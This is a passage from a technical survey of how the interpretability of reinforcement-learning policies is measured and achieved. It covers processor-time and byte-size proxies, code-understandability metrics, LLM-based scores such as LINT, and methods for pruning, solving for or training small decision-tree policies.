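A node also takes more work to compute in some model classes than in others. Lunar Lander, for example, has eight inputs and four actions. A network for it with two layers of four neurons and one output neuron per action has 12 neurons and 76 adjustable numbers. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes and 63 thresholds. The network has about a tenth as many nodes as the tree, but a similar number of adjustable numbers. To get one action, a person needs 64 multiplications with the network and only six comparisons with the tree.

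Timing how long a computer takes to choose an action avoids this problem, but only if every policy runs in the same way. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison that timed neural networks against logic rules without first converting them to a common form. The networks could use fast array operations or a graphics processor, while the rules might run one step at a time.

### Unfolding a policy into plain Python

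Kohler and colleagues use two proxies, one for each part of Lipton's simulatability. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to approximate the effort of working out one decision, and the policy's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading all of it.

Before measuring either, they "unfold" the policy. In ordinary code, a program calls any policy with the same short line, `action = policy.predict(s)`, and a software library does the work out of sight. Unfolding replaces that line with plain Python that spells out every operation in order. With descriptive names added, their unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car looks like this:

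```
left = 0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.63
right = -0.763*position + 8.237*velocity + 0.054
best = left
choice = "accelerate left"
if coast > best:
    best = coast
    choice = "coast"
if right > best:
    choice = "accelerate right"
```

In the version that Kohler and colleagues print, the position is s[0], the velocity is s[1], and the actions have numbers instead of names. The program is short and runs almost instantly, but it is easy to misjudge. If the car is at position 0 and moving right at 0.06, it coasts, because coasting scores 0.73, right 0.55 and left −1.27. A reader who compares only the formulas for left and right could miss this and conclude that the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Neither proxy measures how likely that mistake is.

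For the main experiment, Kohler and colleagues took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. The trees had up to 128 nodes, and the ReLU networks ranged from 2×2 to 16×16. About 35,000 policies were for eight simple control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. For each task, they unfolded the highest-scoring policy of each class and ran it for another 100 episodes on the same processor.

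Before unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same measurements however many parameters they had. After unfolding, trees chose actions faster than networks, but networks could be smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. So no class was the most interpretable by both speed and size.

### How much reward did simple policies lose?

Kohler and colleagues count a task as solved if a policy's reward passes a threshold. They adjusted this threshold for some tasks where they found the standard one too strict.

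| Task | Inputs | Reward needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 200 | A network gave the best trade-off |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly simple policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No tested policy solved it |

On Lunar Lander, the policy could be made simpler up to a point without reducing reward. A network had the best trade-off by both measures, so choosing a tree because trees are "interpretable" would have been a mistake even judged only by these proxies.

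Only policies above a minimum level of interpretability solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise by keeping it from fitting accidental details. The result could instead reflect the difference between trees and networks, because trees tended to score higher on the Atari games and are also faster.

The failure on *Seaquest* is also hard to interpret. Kohler and colleagues say it supports the view that interpretable policies are hard to find when there are many inputs. But they made only 400 policies for all four Atari games, and a larger tree or better training might have succeeded.

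They also trained a model to predict the proxies from features of each task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the total importance when predicting time per action, and 36% when predicting size. This is partly because an unfolded linear policy needs more multiplications when a task has more inputs. The policy for *Seaquest*, which has 18 actions, needs 3,240 multiplications even if most of its weights hardly matter, compared with six for Mountain Car. An ordinary tree test uses one input, however many the task has.

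### Is processor time a good guide to reading time?

Kohler and colleagues say their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they ran no user study themselves. The studies they cite found that people understand trees more easily than models built from equations, and rankings by time per action match this finding. Rankings by size sometimes put networks ahead of trees, and for that result they cite Lipton's untested argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree. Almost any ranking would have matched one of these earlier views, so the agreement is weak evidence that time and size are good proxies for understandability.

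As another check, they generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a given region would lead a network to take certain actions, and timed a verifier on those where no such state exists. Networks that scored as less interpretable took much longer to verify. This result links the proxies only to another machine measurement, and only for networks.

Processor time and reading time probably differ. A processor multiplies −30.830 by 0.043 about as quickly as it checks whether a speed is below 3. Most people can do the check at a glance but need a pencil for the multiplication. Timing a processor therefore probably understates how much easier ordinary trees are for people to follow than weighted sums.

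A program's size in bytes can even increase when the program becomes easier to read. Writing "position" and "velocity" instead of s[0] and s[1] makes the Mountain Car program easier to read but 24 bytes longer. Unfolding also removes patterns that help people. The siren rule for 15 alarms fits in one sentence, but unfolding turns it into 15 tests. Kohler and colleagues note that a loop whose length depends on the state would make the size change during an episode, and leave this for later work.

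VIPER's trees for *Pong* and half-cheetah had far more than 128 nodes, so the experiment also left out the policies that people would find hardest to read.

### Software engineers tried this first

Programmers have wanted an automatic measure of code readability for decades, and some researchers have compared proposed measures with what people understood. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) had 63 students and professional developers each read up to eight of 50 methods from real Java projects. Participants said whether they understood each method. If they said yes, they answered three questions about it with the code hidden. The study produced 444 evaluations.

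The researchers compared these results with 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the developer's experience. The strongest correlations with any measure of understanding were about 0.16, below the 0.3 that the researchers counted as medium. Combining metrics helped somewhat. When shown one method that was understood and one that wasn't, the best combined model could identify which was which about 72% of the time, but the researchers still considered such models far from practical.

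Understandability is difficult to score without people. For example, four lines of Java that fetch a web cookie can have clear names and still puzzle a developer who doesn't know whether the function that gets the cookie can fail. How well people understood a method also depended slightly more on the reader than on the method. A score computed from the code alone can't capture differences between readers.

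These results may not carry over fully to policies. Some of the questions tested whether developers knew particular software libraries, and an unfolded tree uses none. As Bashir and colleagues point out, someone studying a policy may also have the documentation and plenty of time. But a policy's reader still needs to know what the inputs mean, which is similar to knowing a library.

*Cognitive Complexity*, a metric designed to measure understandability, has done better. It adds 1 for each break in a program's straight-line flow, such as a loop or an "if", and more if the break is nested. An "if" inside a loop adds 2, and another inside that adds 3. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations.

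| What people did | Correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Correlation if the metric were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to understand the code | 0.54 | 1 |
| Rating of how understandable it was | −0.29 | −1 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | −0.13 | −1 |

The metric predicts fairly well how long people will take, but gives almost no indication of whether they will be right. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. An auditor can do that, but the operator who has seconds to predict the lander's next action can't, so complex code might cause more mistakes for the operator than these studies found.

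Even this metric would be misleading for policies. A full tree of depth 3 written as nested "if" statements scores at least 17, because the root adds 1, the two tests below it add 2 each and the four below those add 3 each. The linear Mountain Car program scores 2. The three-line ReLU network for cart-pole, with its 4,610 parameters, would score 0 because it contains no loop or branch. The metric works on ordinary code because programmers rarely hide thousands of decisions in arithmetic, as happens in a network.

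*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) tested existing models of readability, or how easy code looks to read. None of them correlated significantly with the participants' ratings. The participants also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any single score could match their ratings.

### Asking one language model to explain and another to rebuild

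Bashir and colleagues proposed LINT (LLM-based interpretability), a score that depends on what a program means as well as on its form. One language model, the explainer, describes a program in ordinary words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the program from that description alone. If the new program behaves like the original, the description must have contained the important information, and the original gets a high score.

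For a set Π of n programs, the score is

LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) Σ B(π, R(E(π, G, C), G)),

where the sum covers every program π in Π. E is the explainer, R is the reconstructor, and G is a description of the programming language, which both receive. B compares the behaviour of two programs, usually from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.

The score depends on C, the instructions given to the explainer. Without them, the explainer could describe a neural network by listing its weights, and the reconstructor could copy the network perfectly even though nobody would understand it. C requires a high-level explanation without programming jargon, and a third model rejects any that contain it. Because language models' answers vary, the reconstructor makes five attempts from each explanation, and the best one counts.

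Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4 on ten simple tasks in C, such as computing factorials and playing tic-tac-toe. For each task, they compared a clear program with a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code. Every clear program scored 1.0 and every contest entry scored 0.0, but the two kinds of program are very easy to tell apart. For a familiar task, an explanation that says little more than "this computes factorials" is enough to write a working program, so a perfect score shows that the model recognised the task but not necessarily that it followed the code.

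The more relevant test used policies for *MicroRTS*, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build structures and train units to fight. A computer wrote 20 of the policies and people wrote ten. Bashir and colleagues made the policies harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on behaviour, 10 or 23 to each computer-written policy and 38 or 71 to each human-written one. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and how often its matches against a fixed set of opponents ended the same way.

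| Policies and measure | Original | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Computer-written, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fell as expected, and the drop is larger than it first appears. A different policy picked at random from the computer-written set chose the same action 73.3% of the time, partly because workers in every policy spend much of the game collecting resources. The explanations closed 79% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect match for the original policies, half of the gap when fewer useless lines were added, and none of it when more were added.

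Useless lines probably make a program harder for people to read, but Bashir and colleagues assumed this without testing it. A simple tool could also delete many such lines, whereas no tool can make a large tree easy to understand if every test in it matters.

One of their examples shows how a high score can hide a misunderstanding. The original policy trains workers before doing anything else, because that instruction sits inside an extra loop. The explanation didn't mention this priority, and the rebuilt program lacked the extra loop. The two programs still behaved identically in the test matches, because at the start of a game the player doesn't yet have the resources for anything else. If a game began with more resources and a barracks, the rebuilt program might train soldiers first, and a person who had relied on the explanation wouldn't know that the original would still train workers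 first.

Hu and colleagues suggest a simpler check on such explanations for their factory-scheduling programs. An explanation must mention only quantities that appear in the program and must get the sign of each one right. Their own explanation of a five-input condition would pass even though it covers only two of the inputs, so the check can catch false statements but not omissions.

Bashir and colleagues warn against training programs to get a high LINT score. Doing so could produce programs whose explanations violate the instructions and convey the code itself, for example by describing each step in everyday words. They recommend using the score to guide design decisions during development and consider studies with people the gold standard. They also acknowledge that the model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the people meant to learn from the policy.

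### Do models and people find the same code hard?

That last warning matters more now than when they used GPT-4. If a model can explain and rebuild every program in a set, every program scores 1, so the score can't show which ones people would find harder. The unfolded Mountain Car policy would probably score 1, since a current model can work out all three of its formulas for any state.

van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, tested this with small patterns in C++ that experiments had shown to confuse programmers, in some cases raising their error rates by as much as 60%. One pattern is writing a number in an unusual form. C++ reads a number that begins with zero in base 8, so 013 means 11. They gave the free versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot 20 examples of each pattern to explain. The explanations were correct in nearly every case, and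 the lowest accuracy for any pattern was 90%, for the unusual numbers.

Predicting a program's output was harder for the models. ChatGPT was right in two of five cases with the unusual numbers, and in all five when the same code used ordinary numbers. But other patterns that confuse people, including ones that depend on the order of operations, caused no drop. These differences are rough because there were only five examples of each pattern, but they suggest that a good explanation from a model is weak evidence that the model can predict what the code will do, and weaker evidence that a person can.

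A model can also rate how readable code is, as the six judges did for ORCAID. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) compared such ratings with human ones for 1,100 pieces of code from six collections. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.537 with people's. The correlation ranged from 0.206 to 0.759 across the collections, and the highest came from only 17 programs with two human ratings each.

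About 120 people gave three Java statements an average of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of their collection. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same statements 18 out of 20. It identified a one-letter name, unexplained true-or-false values and an overlong line, but hardly lowered its score for these faults, underestimating how much they would bother people.

When Wang and Barr deliberately made code worse, for instance by scrambling names or inserting unrelated code, the same model scored the damaged version lower in 95.5% of cases in Java and 92.7% in Python. This matters for LINT because Bashir and colleagues validated it almost entirely with deliberately damaged programs. A score can pass that kind of test and still be mediocre at predicting which of two ordinary programs people will find easier.

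Wang and Barr's own formula did better, with an average correlation of 0.638 on collections not used to fit its weights. It combines 11 quantities, such as the length of the longest line and how improbable the names are according to a small language model. Wang and Barr chose those quantities using all six collections, so the result may be slightly too high. The correlation is also with ratings of readability, and people's opinions of code are an unreliable guide to their understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues' participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of cases, but answered at least two of three questions about it correctly in only 50.2%.

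Rong, Yadavally and colleagues compared models with those test answers in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026). They had nine models answer the same questions or summarise the same code many times, and treated consistent or accurate summaries as a sign of understanding. They conclude that models and people partly agree about which code is understandable, and that models agree most with professional developers.

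The figures don't show much agreement between the models and people. Rong and colleagues mainly report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "understandable" labels that are right with the share of understandable programs it finds. By their labels, people had understood 57% of the programs, so labelling every program "understandable" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.57 / 1.57, or 72.6%. Five of the nine models did that in one of the tests, and the best score for any model in these tests was 72.7%. This also explains the higher figure for professionals, who understood about 76% of the programs. Labelling every program "understandable" there gives an F1 of 86.4%, the score that most of the models got in that test.

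A fairer measure is how often a model ranks a program that people understood above one they didn't. For all readers together, this was close to 50%, the same as guessing. For professionals, it reached between 59% and 71%, depending on the model, at whichever cut-off gave the best result. That may be a real signal, but choosing the cut-off afterwards inflates the figures. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so newer ones might do better.

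Telling a model to answer as a student or a senior engineer didn't reliably bring its answers closer to that group's. Designers therefore can't rely on a model told to play a trainee operator to predict what real trainees will understand.

### Measuring surprise instead of ability

The best evidence that language models can stand in for people comes from studying perplexity. A model processing code assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and perplexity is 1 divided by the probability of the symbol that actually appears. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity with recordings of brain activity from 24 programmers. The recordings showed a signal linked to confusion shortly after a programmer looked at a particular piece of code.

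Higher perplexity correlated with a stronger signal in code with confusing patterns (rank correlation 0.47), but barely did in clear versions of the same code (0.05). Abdelsalam and colleagues also used jumps in perplexity to search for confusing code automatically. The search found 46 of the 72 known patterns but also flagged 27 of the 72 clear replacements.

Perplexity has an advantage over LINT. A line can have high perplexity even when the model can explain what it does, so the score could stay useful after models can explain everything. But it is better at detecting odd lines than large policies. An unfolded tree with 4,096 leaves repeats the same kind of line thousands of times, so the model would soon predict each "if" easily, and most of the perplexity would come from the thresholds. The tree's average perplexity might be no higher than that of a tree with eight leaves.

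*NRevisit* (2025) counts how often a programmer's eyes return to each region of the code, using an eye tracker or an ordinary camera. The counts correlated at between 0.91 and 0.99 with the programmers' mental effort, as measured from brain activity. The method needs a person for every score, so it can't rank 40,000 policies, but it could show which branches of one policy give a particular operator trouble. It would not show whether the operator ended up understanding them correctly.

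### Comparing two versions of a policy

Designers often need to know only whether a change, such as pruning a tree or limiting its splits to two inputs, has made the policy easier to understand. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, found that computers are better at predicting which of two pieces of code is easier to understand than at giving one piece an absolute score. They argue that any single measurement of understanding is noisy, since it depends on who took part and which questions the researchers asked, and that much of this noise matters less in a comparison.

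Researchers trained thousands of models on data from 150 pieces of Java code. Models that predicted how understandable a single piece was beat simple guessing rules by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse. Models that predicted which of two pieces people would find easier beat such rules by up to 137.8% on average, and those that predicted which one a particular developer would find easier beat them by up to 74.7%.

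These percentages show the improvement over guessing, not how often the models were right. About 12,100 of the 12,500 human measurements were ratings of readability. Nobody has yet trained such a model on pairs of policies. Researchers would need people to answer questions about both versions of many policies, but they could then reuse the model whenever they changed a similar kind of tree or program.

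## Can policies be kept small enough to read?

A decision tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests, which a person can read in about a minute. Designers can cut down a larger tree to that size or train a small one from the start. Either way, the policy may lose reward, and it is often hard to tell whether the small size or the training method caused the loss.

### Pruning a distilled tree

The simplest way to shorten a distilled tree is to replace each branch below a fixed depth with a leaf that takes the branch's most common action. Another way is to replace a branch with a leaf when nearly all its training states have the same action. Neither method uses the reward, so either can delete a branch that handles a rare emergency. Ringer and Tokic compare these methods with a third, which checks every cut by running the policy.

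Their program counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited ones and runs the smaller tree. If the reward doesn't fall below a limit, the program keeps the cut. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that matter. The limit lets each cut lower the reward slightly, but never below a floor. Suppose the original tree scores 200, each cut may lower the score by 10 points and the floor is 160. If the current tree scores 180, the next one must score at least 170. If the current tree scores 165, the next one must score at least 160. A lucky score of 230 raises the limit only to 190, which is 10 below the original score, so one good run can't block all further pruning.

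This method did better than the other two on most tasks. The table shows some of its steps in a version of Lunar Lander with continuously variable engines.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

At ten seconds per test, reading the 32-leaf tree once takes about five minutes, compared with 2.8 hours for the original. Its average reward also stays above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. The rise in reward between 116 and 32 leaves may mean that some of the deleted branches were hurting performance, which is how Ringer and Tokic explain a similar rise in Acrobot. But the scores are noisy, with a spread of 91 to 164 points around these averages, so a designer who picks the 32-leaf tree for its high score should test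 it again on new episodes.

Pruning can only remove parts of a strategy, not replace it with a simpler one. In the corridor described earlier, the best policy is to walk left to a side exit, but always walking right earns almost as much reward. If the distilled tree has no leaf for walking right, pruning cannot produce the one-leaf policy that always walks right.

### Searching for the best small tree

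In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) search for the best tree of a given size without first distilling a larger one. Their method requires complete knowledge of the environment, including every state and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

The search works with numbers x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less. The expected reward is the sum of x(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s. The numbers also have to be consistent with one another, because the agent can act in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else:

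Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the probability of moving to s, and the second sum covers every state s′ and action a. Further constraints set x(s, a) to zero unless a tree of the chosen size picks a in s. A general-purpose solver searches for better trees while calculating an upper bound on the reward any such tree could achieve. If the best tree found so far reaches the bound, this proves that no better tree of that size exists.

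Vos and Verwer gave the solver two hours on each of 13 tasks and limited its trees to a depth of 3. The table shows seven of the tasks. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the best policy of any size. VIPER imitated a perfect policy, and its trees had the same size limit.

| Task | States | VIPER | Solver | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
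| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

In eight of the 13 tasks, the solver's tree came close to the best policy of any size. For 3D navigation, a tree that copied the best policy exactly had 68 tests, but a tree with seven tests earned the same reward.

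Imitation can waste a small tree's leaves on situations the tree never encounters. This happened in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it and each move may send it sideways. On the largest map, the perfect policy often passes through the right-hand side, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy what that policy does there. But the agent following VIPER's simpler tree never reached that side, and it fell into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid.

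The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and tic-tac-toe against a random opponent was already too large for it to finish in two hours. Cart-pole doesn't even have a finite number of states.

### Training a small tree from rewards

For most tasks, then, a small tree has to learn from experience. DTPO, which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2024, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs the policy for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected, and calculates how the probabilities should change in each state. It then grows a new tree to fit the changed probabilities and keeps that tree if the training objective improves. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a version in which each leaf keeps only its most probable action, and it finally returns the best of these versions.

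Regrowing the tree requires large batches of data, because each new tree is learned only from the latest batch. A network's weights, by contrast, retain what it learned from earlier data.

DTPO adapts PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. In this comparison, VIPER copies a DQN, a network that estimates the value of each action. The trees from both methods had at most 16 leaves.

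| Task | PPO network | DTPO tree | DQN network | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 492.6 | 493.8 | 305.6 | 367.1 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −149 | −628 | −154 | −207 |
| 3D navigation | 53.2 | 49.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger and antelope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The trees mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks as networks trained in the same way. On the large Frozen Lake map, even the PPO network learned almost nothing, so DTPO's low score there is little evidence about trees. Pendulum is an exception. The PPO network did well there, and VIPER found a much better tree than DTPO's at the same size, so DTPO missed a good small tree that existed.

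Taking the best of six runs, Vos and Verwer got near-optimal rewards with 4 leaves on cart-pole, 8 on the smallest Frozen Lake map and 16 on Pendulum. For the cart-pole swing-up, they report 64 leaves in the text but at least 128 in a caption.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which uses gradients to train a tree without regrowing it. For each test in the tree, SYMPOL computes a smooth value between 0 and 1 and rounds it to yes or no. The agent acts on the rounded answer, but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. This avoids the loss in performance from training a soft tree and converting it afterwards. On a pendulum task, a soft tree scored −310 before conversion and −1,343 after.

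Training is still unstable, because a small change to the first test can send many states down different paths. The new policy then visits different states, so the data change too. Marton and colleagues stabilize training by collecting more steps per round as it goes on, up to 128 times the initial number, and by increasing the batch size at the same rate.

SYMPOL's trees could have up to 255 nodes, but removing redundant branches left an average of 50.5. The trees matched the neural network on cart-pole, where both scored 500, and nearly matched it on Mountain Car. On a small grid with a gap in a wall of lava, the tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760, but on Lunar Lander the tree scored −57 and the network 241. Ringer and Tokic's tree, pruned to 32 leaves, scored 206 on Lunar Lander with variable engines. The two versions of the task aren't identical, but SYMPOL's training probably explains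 much of its shortfall.

Marton and colleagues also found a flaw in a policy by reading a small tree. In a grid task called DistShift, the agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but only by following the wall and avoiding lava. It had not learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did agents with other kinds of policy. Retraining with random positions fixed the problem.

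### Letting the agent ask before it acts

Topin and colleagues made building a decision tree a task in itself, which they call an iterative bounding MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) The policy sees only a lower and an upper bound for each input, not the state itself. It can take extra actions that test whether an input is below some value, and each result tightens a bound. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the state changes and the bounds return to their widest values. The tests between two ordinary actions therefore form one path through a tree, and the action that follows them is the leaf. Each test carries a small penalty, which discourages long paths.

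The four-cell grid mentioned earlier shows how this works. Both coordinates run from 0 to 2, and the goal is the bottom-right cell, where every action earns a reward of 1. The best tree checks whether x is at most 1, then moves right if it is and down if it isn't. An agent in the top-left cell checks x, moves right, checks x again and moves down.

Kohler and colleagues prove that training such an agent is the same as training a memoryless policy under partial observability. The policy sees only part of the true state, here the bounds, and it can't use anything it saw earlier because a tree starts again at its root for every decision. Finding the best deterministic policy of this kind is NP-hard, even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works.

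The grid also shows why learning goes wrong. Before the first question, the policy has no information about which of the four cells the agent is in. Moving down immediately is ideal in the top-right cell, but in the top-left cell it leads away from the tree's route, and an agent that keeps moving down gets stuck. The learning algorithm can store only one value for "move down without asking", averaged over these cases. That average depends on how often the agent visits each cell, so it shifts whenever the policy changes.

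In this grid, asking a question also uses up a turn, during which an agent at the goal receives no reward. Kohler and colleagues therefore studied versions that reward the agent for asking. With a reward of 0.5 for asking and a discount factor of 0.99, the best tree has a value of 73.9 by their formulas, compared with 49.8 for a policy that always moves in one direction. Yet Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to always move in one direction in nearly all of 100 runs. Over a wider range of settings, its success rate was the 3% mentioned earlier. Letting the algorithm use the true state during training, while still hiding it from the policy, helped somewhat but not enough.

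As a check, they tried a task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. The hidden state no longer complicates learning in this task, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. This supports their explanation, but the task is also easier because actions have no later consequences.

Kohler and colleagues then repeated Topin and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, with trees of depth 2 and a maximum score of 200. Topin and colleagues had found that direct training and imitation did about equally well. In the repetition, direct training with its best settings averaged 53 with one algorithm and 139 with another, while a typical imitated tree scored 185. Some runs of direct training reached 160 or 175, so it could find good trees, but not reliably. Topin and colleagues had not specified some details, such as how they limited the depth, so Kohler and colleagues had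 to try several versions.

Imitation can also fail on the four-cell grid. All actions at the goal earn the same reward, so a perfect teacher, whether a network or a table of values, may happen to move left there. The teacher then uses three actions (left, right and down), which a tree with two leaves can't copy. As a result, VIPER often missed the best tree. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found it.

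### Programs that an expert can edit

INTERPRETER, the method behind the short Pong program described earlier, fits small trees to a network's actions and writes them out as Python. Its tests can use a single input or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. Kohler and colleagues included differences because the boundaries in networks are often diagonal. A difference is a sum with weights fixed at 1 and −1, which makes it much easier to read than the sums in earlier sections, at least when both inputs are positions on the same screen.

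The number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *Seaquest*, 172 inputs give 14,706 pairs, so INTERPRETER first removes inputs that never change. That leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games. Trees that could test only one input per node did far worse, even with many nodes. INTERPRETER fell short of the network in *Tennis*. Among the simulated robots, it matched the network on half-cheetah and the swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

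Experts could improve some of these programs by hand. The *Seaquest* network collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game's reward did not encourage it. One extra line at the top of a 32-node program sent the submarine up when a diver's recorded position was above zero. This raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. For *Tennis*, Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a rule to switch between them. The combination beat a single 64-node program.

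A short, exact program can still obscure a simple rule. A human expert's policy for fertilising maize applied 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER reproduced every decision with a program of five tests, but one test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the plants' biomass. An agronomist confirmed that the program relied on sensible inputs, though a farmer would surely prefer the schedule of three dates.

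### Must a readable policy perform worse?

Vos and Verwer conclude from their solver's results that performance and interpretability don't trade off in small environments. The proof that small oblique trees can solve certain mazes also supports this. Ringer and Tokic, by contrast, found that on most tasks, pruning past a certain point made the reward drop sharply.

These findings are compatible. A tree with 16 leaves can express every policy that a tree with eight leaves can, so the best attainable reward never falls as the size limit rises. In blackjack, that reward stops rising by eight leaves. On the smallest Frozen Lake map, the best tree of depth 3 scores 0.96, so limiting the depth to 3 provably lowers the reward slightly.

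So a small tree can beat a network only because training left the network worse than it could have been. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments on the standard Lunar Lander, the network scored 149 and the tree distilled from it scored 233. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had fitted accidental details, which the tree smoothed out. That is a real benefit of simplicity, but the tree might have had no advantage over a better-trained network.

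A low score for a small tree is just as ambiguous. The solver's 0.43 in tic-tac-toe can't be the best possible score for a tree of depth 3, because VIPER found one that scored 0.80. For the tiger and antelope, nobody knows whether 0.52 is close to the best possible score.

The robot tasks provide the best evidence of a serious trade-off between size and performance, but that evidence isn't conclusive. On Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned less than half the network's reward even with up to 1,024 leaves. This may be partly because constant leaves are badly suited to movements that need continual adjustment. ORCAID, which puts formulas in the leaves, did much better on Hopper, but its model had hundreds of parts.

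The results on half-cheetah conflict. INTERPRETER matched its network with a small program, while Ringer and Tokic's far larger tree lost almost half the reward. INTERPRETER's use of differences might explain its better result, or its network may have been easier to match, since Kohler and colleagues report scores relative to the network. No solver can yet prove which small tree is best for such a robot, so the claim that no small policy works remains a conjecture.

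### Did anyone test the small policies on readers?

Most of this research reports the size of a policy and assumes that a smaller one is easier to understand.

| Method | Size of the policies | Evidence about readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 6 leaves for cart-pole, 32 for Lunar Lander | None, only the number of leaves |
| Solver for optimal trees | At most 8 leaves | None, only size |
| DTPO | 16 leaves in the main comparison | The researchers explained two trees themselves |
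| SYMPOL | 50.5 nodes on average | The researchers found a flaw by reading a tree |
| Iterative bounding, 2026 repetition | Depth of at most 2 for cart-pole | None, only size |
| INTERPRETER | 16 to 64 nodes | 19 practitioners rated policies for Pong |

The 19 machine learning practitioners rated how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings of the four methods. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that the study was limited and that people outside the field should take part. Because the practitioners rated their own understanding, the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted the paddle's next move or spotted the program's reliance on the opponent.
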